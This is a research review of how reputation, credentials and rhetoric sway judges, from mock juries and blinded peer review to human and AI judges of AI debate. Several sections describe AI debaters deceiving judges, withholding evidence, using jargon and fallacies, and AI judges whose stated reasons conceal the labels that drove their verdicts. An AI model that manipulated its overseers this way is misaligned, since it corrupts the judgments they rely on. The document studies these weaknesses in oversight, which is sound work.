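This doesn't refute Cooper and colleagues' result, because the DNA testimony was probably closer to their plain version, in which credentials didn't help the biochemist either. Jurors in the first experiment found the expert's explanation satisfying, rating it about 6 out of 7.

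Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to vote guilty. Each extra point on the seven-point satisfaction scale was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a guilty verdict in the first experiment and 1.5 times in the second. That is only partly reassuring, because an explanation can satisfy a listener without being valid, and a juror who already thinks the defendant is guilty may be easier to satisfy. In the second experiment, jurors found the same explanation more satisfying from a man with a doctorate than from a man with a bachelor's degree, although a woman's degree made no difference. Credentials may therefore have affected how good the explanation seemed, even though they had no detectable effect on the verdict.

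### What cross-examination changes

Cooper and colleagues' video included an opposing expert but no cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness. Salerno and colleagues studied cross-examination with 192 students in 32 six-person juries, using a similar dispute about PCBs. One expert relied on a sound study of rats, and the other on a study that had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers varied which side had the sound study and counted a verdict as accurate when it favored that side.

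In every trial, lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. For half of the juries, the lawyer questioning the expert with the weak study also pointed out the study's flaws, much as a debater refutes an opponent's argument.

Jurors who heard about the flaws were more confident in the accurate verdict. In the statistical model, the benefit was about 4 points on a 22-point scale, but the raw averages differ by only 1 point, so the improvement may be small. Jurors who didn't hear about the flaws still leaned towards the better study, averaging about 15 on the same scale, where the midpoint is 11.5.

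The refutation affected the experts' credibility much more after jurors had discussed it. Before deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated both experts about 4.5 out of 6 for credibility. Afterwards, they rated the expert with the sound study 5.1 and the other 3.5. Among jurors who had heard only the personal attacks, the gap after deliberation was 0.4 points. A judge who decides an AI debate alone has no other jurors to explain why a flaw matters, so the debater may have to use another turn to explain it.

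Attacks on credentials can also help the right side win. Juries were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when members who already favoured it talked more about the experts' credentials and pay, relative to the science. Salerno and colleagues suggest that these comments persuade people who don't follow the scientific argument. But a juror defending the weak study could use the same tactic, and an AI debater assigned the false answer would have a strong incentive to learn it.

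Neither mock trial shows whether refutation can overcome an advantage in reputation, because Cooper and colleagues left out cross-examination and Salerno and colleagues gave the experts similar credentials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research. To test whether refutation can overcome reputation in debate, an experiment would need to give the better-known debater the worse argument, let the opponent expose its flaw, and vary how hard the exchange is to follow.

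### One paper with a famous author, an unknown author or neither

Researchers studying peer review can change the author's name on a paper and keep everything else the same. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did this with a finance paper by two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed only Inoua's name, only Smith's, or neither.

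| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Showing Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2 compared with showing no name, while showing Inoua's name halved them. Some deference to Smith could be reasonable, because authors choose their own claims and reviewers couldn't check everything behind the results.

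But the name also changed reviewers' answers to questions about the manuscript itself. Compared with when they saw neither name, they agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name, and less strongly when they saw Inoua's. The data and conclusions were identical, so this looks like the bias in the answering-machine experiment, where a trusted source led people to interpret ambiguous evidence more favourably. Huber and colleagues call it a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's judgments of others.

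Reviewers were also more willing to review the paper under the famous name. Among those who replied, 39 per cent agreed when the invitation named Smith as the author, compared with 29 per cent when it named Inoua. Reviewers who agreed knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper more leniently than those who learned the name later. This offset part of Inoua's disadvantage, and the remaining difference from fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. A judge who must read both debaters can't choose whom to judge by name, so the comparison among reviewers whose invitations didn't name an author is the better guide to AI debate.

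The experiment used a single paper, and few authors are as eminent as a Nobel laureate. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, measured the effect of more ordinary prestige at a computer science conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and gave each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names (single-blind) and two who couldn't (double-blind). Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. These multipliers are close to the 1.7 for a visible high score on ChangeMyView.

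Reviewers at the conference could bid for the papers they wanted to read. Those who saw names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured papers from top institutions, so some may have received work by researchers they already liked. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers were not matched to papers at random, so the multipliers may reflect more than the effect of names on judgement.

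### Do names make reviews more accurate?

If famous authors write better papers, hiding their names could make reviews less accurate. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) tested this by collecting reviews with and without authors' names for 530 submissions to the conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, many of whose members study bias.

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reports that when reviewers could see names, scores were 0.19 standard deviations higher for each step up in the coauthors' average seniority. Most of this advantage disappeared when the names were hidden. But seeing the names didn't make the scores more accurate. Neither kind of review predicted which accepted talks would be good, and both predicted equally well which submissions would later be published. If journals also favour well-known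 authors, reviewers who saw the names should have predicted publication better.

Hiding names doesn't necessarily help reviewers find mistakes, however. In a 1998 experiment at the *British Medical Journal*, editors inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, with or without the authors' names. Boudreau reports that the 221 who replied found about two errors on average, whether or not they saw the names, and that 16 per cent found none. But the reviewers who saw no names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. In AI debate, the opponent would be responsible for finding the errors.

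Anonymity can also make reviewers stricter. *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* (2023), a British Ecological Society announcement, describes a randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* that compared reviews with and without authors' names. Boudreau reports that hiding names lowered average scores, especially for authors from high-income countries and places where people speak English well. Whether anonymity raises or lowers average scores seems to depend on whose names the reviewers would otherwise have seen.

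### How often reviewers identify anonymous authors

Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because reviewers can recognise a research programme, a method or an author's habit of citing their own work. In the trials Boudreau describes, 26 per cent of reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* correctly named the authors, as did 27 per cent in a 1990 trial at another medical journal and about 46 per cent at the *American Economic Review*. Anonymity at the second medical journal sometimes failed because of editing mistakes, such as names left in tables and figures.

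In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who had written each paper. Between 74 and 90 per cent of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right. Familiarity with a field may therefore give reviewers false confidence that they know the author, and a wrong guess can let someone else's reputation influence their judgement of the paper.

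Anonymity seems to fail most often for well-known authors, whose names are most likely to influence reviewers. Reviewers at the *American Economic Review* were especially good at identifying them. Tomkins and colleagues also describe software that identified who wrote 40 to 50 per cent of anonymous papers, and 80 per cent when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. An AI model that has produced thousands of debate transcripts would be far more prolific than that, so it may be identifiable even when its name is hidden.

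Counting correct guesses may also understate the problem, because a reviewer who can't name the author may still recognise an expensive dataset or a well-funded laboratory and infer that the work comes from a prestigious institution. Removing the name from the first page leaves other signs of identity in place. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2022), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, note that explicit and subtle signs can appear throughout a piece of work.

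Another approach is to reveal the names after reviewers have given their scores. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, studied a theoretical computer science conference that did this and let reviewers revise their assessments. Most reviewers said they hadn't known or been able to guess the authors. After seeing the names, reviewers changed the overall score in only 7.1 per cent of reviews, and the changes weren't clearly related to the rank of the authors' institutions.

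This gives some support to the prediction that late naming weakens the effect of reputation. However, readers in the laboratory experiments learned the source before giving any opinion, while the conference reviewers had already submitted a score and would have had to decide to change it. The conference also had no comparison group that saw the names from the start, so Shah's results can't show how much influence the delay removed.

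### Specialist judges and close decisions

Training evidently doesn't make judges immune to reputation. Researchers reviewed the same finance paper very differently when it carried different authors' names, and authors' seniority influenced reviewers from a society that studies judgement. Wanting to be fair doesn't seem to be enough either, since Cooper and colleagues had asked their jurors to pay close attention and reach a reasoned decision. Neither the reviewers nor the jurors had much to lose by being wrong, so these experiments don't test whether personal stakes would help.

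Of the experiments described here, only the PCB trial shows directly that difficulty makes credentials matter more, and it was small. The peer-review trials didn't compare easy papers with hard ones. But the conference trial by Pleskac and colleagues suggests that reputation could matter most when the candidates are hard to tell apart. Boudreau reports that scores with and without names had a correlation of 0.45 for low-rated submissions and 0.19 for high-rated ones. The two scoring systems agreed on only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions.

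Most of that disagreement was probably noise, because reviewers working under the same rules also disagreed a lot. Unlike noise, though, an advantage for senior authors consistently favours the same people.

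## AI debates judged by people

Most experiments on AI debate with human judges have tested whether debate helps people find the right answer. They provide indirect evidence about reputation, because the debaters were usually anonymous or copies of one AI model. But they show how often judges choose the wrong answer when they can't rely on either debater's reputation, and how much presentation alone can change their verdicts.

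### Questions about a story the judge hasn't read

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and the judge had not. The judge had to use only the debate to choose between two possible answers to a question about the story. The questions came from a collection in which most readers answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone with unlimited time answered correctly.

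In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge's screen highlighted genuine quotations, but a debater could still quote selectively. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, and could also ask the debaters questions.

Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates between people, many of them from New York University's debating team, and in 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had kept key evidence from the judge.

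When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. In consultancies, where it argued alone, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). Today's models argue far better, so this result is weak evidence about them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) also had language models debate reading-comprehension questions. Rahman and colleagues report that its human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy.

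Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in debates between people. In 46 per cent of these debates, the debater with the right answer had missed useful evidence, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after a single round. The researchers blamed a debater's superficial behaviour in 13 per cent and rhetoric or style in 8 per cent, and a wrong verdict could have several causes. Style therefore seems to have misled few judges when they had plenty of time, did not know the debaters' names and could rely on an opponent to check each claim. The true share may be higher, since style can influence judges without appearing in their stated reasons.

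The researchers also hid from the judge which debater took longer to write a speech. Debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer, so the judge saw neither speech until both debaters had finished.

Debate hasn't always helped human judges. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), who used questions from the same collection but gave judges 90 seconds with the story and only one or two turns of argument. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. This result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the judges also couldn't question the debaters and could read part of the story themselves.

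In debates about counterintuitive physics questions, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a debater defending a wrong answer could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in debates about stories, where a quotation can often settle the dispute. Reputation could have the most influence when such arguments do arise, because the judge has little to go on except the debaters themselves.

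### Contested claims about COVID-19

Judges in the story debates began with no strong opinion, but Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 68 people in the United States as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed several claims. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. In consultancy, GPT-4o defended the right answer about half the time.

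Each judge gave a verdict before and after hearing the arguments. The share of correct verdicts changed as follows:

| Judges' existing views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. After the exchange, mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

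Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy largely because they gave up correct answers. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it about 60 per cent of the time and sceptical judges about 39 per cent. This may be because people who accept mainstream science are also more willing to defer to an adviser who appears to cite it, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

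Although the consultants and debaters had no credentials, they cited sources that did. One consultant had to argue against the true claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the virus. It mentioned a study of an outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou, blamed the direction of the airflow instead of the air conditioning, and cited the World Health Organization and unnamed experts. The judge, a sceptic, asked whether air conditioners don't just recirculate air that contains the virus, but still went from 75 per cent confidence that the claim was true to complete confidence that it was false. The judge explained the change partly by saying "I agree with AI".

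Judges could not read the sources, so they couldn't check whether a respected organisation had said what the speaker implied. The names may still have been somewhat informative, because the researchers supplied reliable sources for the true answer and unreliable ones for the false answer. A judge who recognised the difference would have had good reason to prefer one side. Rahman and colleagues did not separate the effect of a source's name from that of the evidence attributed to it, so the reputation of the cited sources may have contributed to both the right and the wrong verdicts.

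The comparison with consultancy probably also makes debate look better than it is. All 68 judges took part in consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were only slightly more accurate at the start of the debates than the consultancy judges had been at the start of theirs, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised on the consultancies.

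### Detective stories with a manipulated side

In an October 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues at Brown University gave one debater a rhetorical advantage. In each of four short detective puzzles, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater gave three speeches. In one puzzle, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. The thief wears pointed heels that leave marks in thick carpet. The innocent suspect, a retired colonel, has a coat with large pockets, but the hostess put it in a closet when he arrived.

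Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated versions, which made 68 debates in total. To create a manipulated version, an AI model rewrote the later speeches of one side and left the other side's speeches alone. There were four kinds of manipulation:

- Anchoring made the debater's first point the standard for judging everything that followed.
- Fallacies introduced faulty reasoning, such as presenting two explanations as the only possible ones.
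- Jargon described ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical language.
- Verbosity made the case longer by adding another supporting reason.

The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one debate without seeing the original story and picked the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. Of the 297 who read a manipulated debate, about 59 per cent chose the manipulated side. The researchers manipulated each side about equally often, so the figure would have been about 50 per cent if the manipulations had no effect. Liu and colleagues report a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). They registered this test in advance, so they are unlikely to have found the effect by trying many analyses.

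The side that spoke first won 67 per cent of verdicts when its own speeches were manipulated and 50 per cent when its opponent's were. The reported shift of 8.6 points is half of that gap. In ordinary debates, the first speaker won 71 per cent of verdicts, slightly more than when its speeches were manipulated. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the higher figure could easily be due to chance. Even so, the experiment gives better evidence of a difference between the two manipulated conditions than of an improvement over ordinary speeches.

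The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers chose the debates. Before showing a manipulated debate to people, they tested it on six AI judges and regenerated it unless at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. A debater who used more jargon without this screening might therefore gain less. But training would select for persuasive speeches over many more rounds, so a trained debater might gain more.

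A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. The researchers kept the opponent's speeches fixed, so the rebuttal answered the accusation but couldn't point out a fallacy or translate jargon, which debate relies on the opponent to do. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when the opponent can respond, but the opponent in their experiment couldn't respond to the presentation itself, so the results show only how vulnerable judges are before an opponent challenges it.

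Using only four stories also limits the result. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points reflects variation between judges, but the effect could also be larger or smaller with new stories. Estimating how much it varies from story to story would require more than four.

### Sounding like an expert

Jargon is the manipulation closest to reputation, since it makes a debater sound more expert without adding evidence. The instructions for the debater gave an example in which a witness's mistake about timing becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency". The results for the four manipulations were:

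| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side (percentage points) | p-value | Judges who identified the manipulated side | Judges who also identified the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | 0.11 | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | 0.20 | 28% | 8% |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | 0.05 | 35% | 21% |

None of the four effects was statistically significant alone, and there was no sign that the manipulations differed in strength. If jargon works about as well as the others, its true effect is probably near the pooled average. But the interval for jargon runs from about −4 to 18 points, which is compatible with no effect and also with one twice that average, so the experiment doesn't show that jargon works.

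Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also contained a second relevant reason with supporting facts, and a judge can sensibly give that some weight. Jargon is a cleaner test of presentation because the evidence stayed the same.

Judges also seemed not to notice the jargon. After the verdict, 49 per cent of those who had read a debate with jargon reported biased behaviour by the debaters, the same share as among those who had read an ordinary debate. Only 6 of the 75 correctly identified both the side and the manipulation. Judges' self-rated familiarity with the particular bias made no difference to whether they sided with the manipulated debater.

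The debaters appeared only as "Side A" and "Side B", so the experiment didn't test how a debater's credentials change the effect of jargon. In the mock trial about PCBs, difficult language seemed to help the biochemist when he had impressive credentials and hurt him when he had modest ones. If AI debates work the same way, hiding names would remove some of the benefit of jargon, and this experiment would understate how much a famous debater could gain from it.

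### Noticing a manipulation doesn't make the verdict right

Across all four manipulations, 88 of the 297 judges (30 per cent) correctly named the manipulated side. Only 33 (11 per cent) also recognised the kind of manipulation. Some of these would have been lucky guesses.

Judges who named the manipulated side as biased voted for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may have led these judges to discount the argument. But judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, so those who had just rejected one side's case may have been more inclined to call that side biased.

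The judges who named the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the other judges. Distrusting a manipulated argument helps a judge if its conclusion is false but hurts if it is true, so the judge still has to work out whether the evidence supports the accusation.

Judges' confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy either. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. The judges' explanations did not reveal the influence of the manipulations. Few of the 242 explanations analysed mentioned any bias, and judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater about as often as those who cited a suspect's opportunity or behaviour. One judge in the necklace case called the side accusing the colonel more persuasive because it mentioned his large pockets.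 That side's speeches had been padded, but the judge's explanation does not suggest that length played a part.

Speaking order may have mattered more than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences in how hard the stories were.

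The results for individual stories give some evidence that speaking first is a real advantage. Among judges who explained their verdicts, about 70 per cent sided with the first speaker in three stories, including one in which that speaker accused an innocent railway porter. Judges split almost evenly on the fourth. Visitors to a puzzle website who had read the full story about the porter were more likely to suspect the real culprit, so the debate may have misled its judges. An experiment would have to swap the speakers within each story to measure the effect of order properly.

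### Two kinds of harm

Judges found the culprit in 51 per cent of ordinary debates and 52 per cent of manipulated ones. But the published counts imply that judges were right about 60 per cent of the time when the manipulated side accused the culprit, and about 43 per cent when it accused the innocent suspect. The averages barely differ because the researchers manipulated each side equally often, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

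Manipulation can harm training even when average accuracy stays the same. In these debates, a manipulative debater facing an ordinary one won about 59% of the time, whichever suspect it accused. If each win earns a reward, training will encourage manipulation in debaters defending true answers as well as false ones. Once both debaters manipulate, the judge has to read two manipulative cases and neither debater gains an advantage, but either would be at a disadvantage if it alone stopped. Liu and colleagues didn't train any debaters or manipulate both sides of the same debate, so this effect on training is a prediction based on the rewards. It also assumes that the opponent can't make the manipulation backfire.

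The other harm is a direct loss of accuracy, which occurs when the debater with the false answer manipulates more. That debater has a stronger motive to manipulate, because a debater with good evidence can often win by presenting it. Rahman and colleagues found that AI consultants defending a false answer urged judges to question the evidence and sources behind their beliefs in 20 to 23 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for consultants defending a true one. This tactic isn't manipulative in itself, but the small difference shows that a model may argue differently depending on whether its answer is true.

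The judges in the detective experiment were barely better than chance, so it is worth working out what the same manipulation might do to better ones. In the statistical model, manipulation multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. Suppose a judge is right in 80 per cent of ordinary debates, which means odds of 4 to 1, and that the same multiplier applies:

| Who manipulates | Odds of a correct verdict | Accuracy |
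|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4 | 80% |
| Only the side with the true answer | 4 × 1.44 = 5.8 | 85% |
| Only the side with the false answer | 4 ÷ 1.44 = 2.8 | 74% |

If the true and false sides manipulate equally often, the judge's average accuracy is about 79 per cent, almost the same as before. If only the false side manipulates, accuracy falls from 80 to 74 per cent.

When the rules assign sides at random, a well-known debater defends the true answer about half the time. Its reputation could then cause some correct verdicts and some wrong ones, and average accuracy may hardly change. Claims of authority could lower average accuracy, because a debater chooses when to make them and might boast about its expertise mainly when its evidence is weak.

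### What judges knew about the debaters, and how long they had

The three experiments gave judges the following information and time:

| Experiment | How the debaters appeared | Time for judging |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Anonymous until after the verdict, with no record or credentials shown | No limit, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two copies of the same AI model, which cited named sources | Three rounds, taking about 11 minutes on average |
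| Liu and colleagues | "Side A" and "Side B", with no record or credentials shown | No upper limit, and a minimum of about 61 to 83 seconds |

None of these experiments varied a debater's reputation, for example by showing the same debate with an impressive record beside one debater for some judges and beside the other debater for the rest. They therefore don't show how often a human judge in an AI debate would choose the more reputable side, or how many extra mistakes that would cause. The accuracy figures of 84 and 70 per cent apply to debates in which judges had no record or credentials by which to rank the speakers.

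The debate experiments also didn't test the prediction that time pressure makes reputation count for more. The detective debates were only about 600 to 800 words long, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. But judges can hurry even without a deadline. Participants in the detective experiment were paid a fixed $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, so finishing quickly raised their hourly pay by more than careful reading was likely to. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, and many still ended debates too early.

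Going by the jargon result, a direct test would need about 400 judgements to have a good chance of detecting a 7-point shift in verdicts caused by a reputable label. Only 75 people judged the debates with jargon. Testing whether the label matters more in difficult debates than in easy ones would take several times 400 judgements.

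## AI judges shown labels about who wrote an answer

A weaker AI model judges many debates, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Researchers have tested AI judges for deference to reputation more directly than they have tested human debate judges, by showing a model the same texts under different author labels and counting how often its verdicts change.

### Swapping the labels on two answers

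Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave two AI judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories. People wrote all the texts, but the prompt added a made-up line attributing each one to a human, an expert in the field, an AI model or an unknown source. The judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason.

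The researchers measured the labels' influence by swapping them and leaving the texts unchanged. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown", but in only 44 when the labels were reversed. The swap therefore made a difference of 18 percentage points. At least 18 verdicts must have changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

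Swapping the labels takes the advantage from one answer and gives it to the other, so the 18-point difference counts the label's effect twice. GPT-4o chose the "expert" answer 62 times out of 100 in one arrangement and 56 times (100 minus 44) in the other. The average is 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. The label therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 1.44, roughly as much as manipulative rhetoric improved a debater's odds with human judges in the detective-story debates. Some of the effect may come from distrust of an "unknown" source rather than deference to an expert.

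The swings for the other labels, in percentage points towards the first label named, were:

| Labels swapped | GPT-4o, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human and unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human and AI | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| AI and unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

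Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that AI judges prefer experts to other humans, humans to AI models, and AI models to unknown sources. The evidence for ranking experts above other humans is limited. The study showed the "expert" label only to GPT-4o, only on factual answers, and never against the "human" label. Experts rank first because the "expert" label beat the unknown source by 18 points, while the "human" label beat the unknown source by 7. Many of the other swings are only a few verdicts in 100 and might not recur with a different set of pairs, although all of them point the same way.

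### Explanations that don't mention the label

Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its justifications. Both cited qualities such as clarity or completeness, even when a verdict had changed only because the labels did. The format made this more likely, since the judge had to state its choice before explaining why that response was better, so the explanation could not have guided the verdict.

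A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added other labels, including "educated" and "uneducated" authors. On the stories, swapping the education labels moved verdicts by 8 points for GPT-4o and by 74 for Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. Averaged over all the judges and labels, the swings were somewhat larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18), which fits the laboratory finding that a source has more influence when the merits are ambiguous.

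Some of these judges mentioned the labels in their reasons, but that was a poor guide to whether a label had affected their verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories shifted by 65 points depending on the author's education, which it mentioned in only 1.5 per cent of its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its reasons on factual answers, where that label barely changed its verdicts. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is a much better check for bias than reading the reasons.

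### Endorsements from experts of different ranks

A debater can also use someone else's reputation by saying that an expert agrees. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested the simplest version of this on 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After each multiple-choice question in mathematics, law or medicine, they added one line with an unexplained endorsement, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. The endorser held one of four ranks, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician, and endorsed either the correct answer or a wrong one.

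Mistaken endorsements generally did more damage the higher the endorser's rank. The clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which answered 54 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly without any endorsement. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| Endorser | Change when the endorser is right (percentage points) | Change when the endorser is wrong (percentage points) |
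|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A single line in which a physician endorsed a wrong answer cut the model's accuracy from 54 to about 19 per cent. It also made the model more confident, in that its probabilities were concentrated on fewer answers. A correct endorsement from a first-year student made the model less accurate than no endorsement did. Two of Google's Gemma models showed the same pattern on these questions. The student's low rank seems to have counted against the answer, much as a middling score counted against challengers on ChangeMyView.

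Endorsers of every rank were right half the time, as debaters are when the rules assign sides at random, so the physician's title carried no information about which answer was correct. The physician's endorsement raised the model's accuracy when it was right and lowered it by nearly as much when it was wrong, so the model's average accuracy would not show the deference.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were about as susceptible to the labels as the other models. But the researchers took each answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so no model wrote out any reasoning. The result shows that this training doesn't protect a model that answers immediately, but a judge that worked through the question first might still resist an answer attributed to a physician.

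This method also made the models look weak. On the algebra problems, they scored between 18 and 36 per cent without an endorsement, not far from guessing. Qwen-2.5-14B scored higher with a wrong endorsement than with none, which suggests that its baseline score was unreliable. The comparison between ranks is more trustworthy, because those prompts differed only in the endorser's title. Even Qwen-2.5-14B scored lower when the wrong endorsement came from a professor than when it came from a high-school student.

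Mammen and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of this deference. They had each model read correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without labels, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity as it answered the medical questions, it followed mistaken physicians less. An expert's title and an expert's style therefore seem to affect the model partly through the same internal representation. If so, a judge that couldn't see a debater's name would still be open to the same influence from the debater's vocabulary. But the two styles also differed in formality, so the researchers may have removed something broader than a sense of expertise.

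### Model names as reputations

AI judges appear to have learned the reputations of different AI models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

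Posts tended to do better when labelled "Claude" and worse when labelled "Gemini", whichever model had written them. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45 per cent of the time without names and 11 per cent with the true names. Claude chose its own posts 47 per cent of the time without names, 60 per cent with the true names, and 18 per cent when those posts were labelled "Gemini".

Labels shifted these votes by up to 50 percentage points, and ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. A debate judge also has to pick a winner, so the votes are more relevant to debate than the ratings. The test used only ten titles, so the exact percentages could easily differ for another set of posts.

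When Claude judges a post labelled "Claude", it has two possible reasons to favour it. The name suggests that the author is good, and it also suggests that the author is Claude. Favouring the post for the second reason is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two reasons by leaving out names. They asked ten models to choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, and then to rate one another's choices. The ingredients were ready-made sentences, so no judge could recognise its own writing style.

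Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Self-preference returned when the prompt included labels. Judges scored a set of ingredients 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own selection than when it was labeled as another language model's. The effect was about the same whether or not the label was true.

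Self-preference can therefore arise from a label alone, which may explain some of Claude's preference for the name "Claude". Self-preference can't explain why Gemini marked down its own name, or why ChatGPT voted for Claude's posts more often once it saw who had written them. Those results look like effects of reputation. Chae and colleagues did not measure reputation, which would require names. Neither self-preference nor reputation should favour a side when two copies of one model debate under truthful labels.

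### Newer judges and judges that can check

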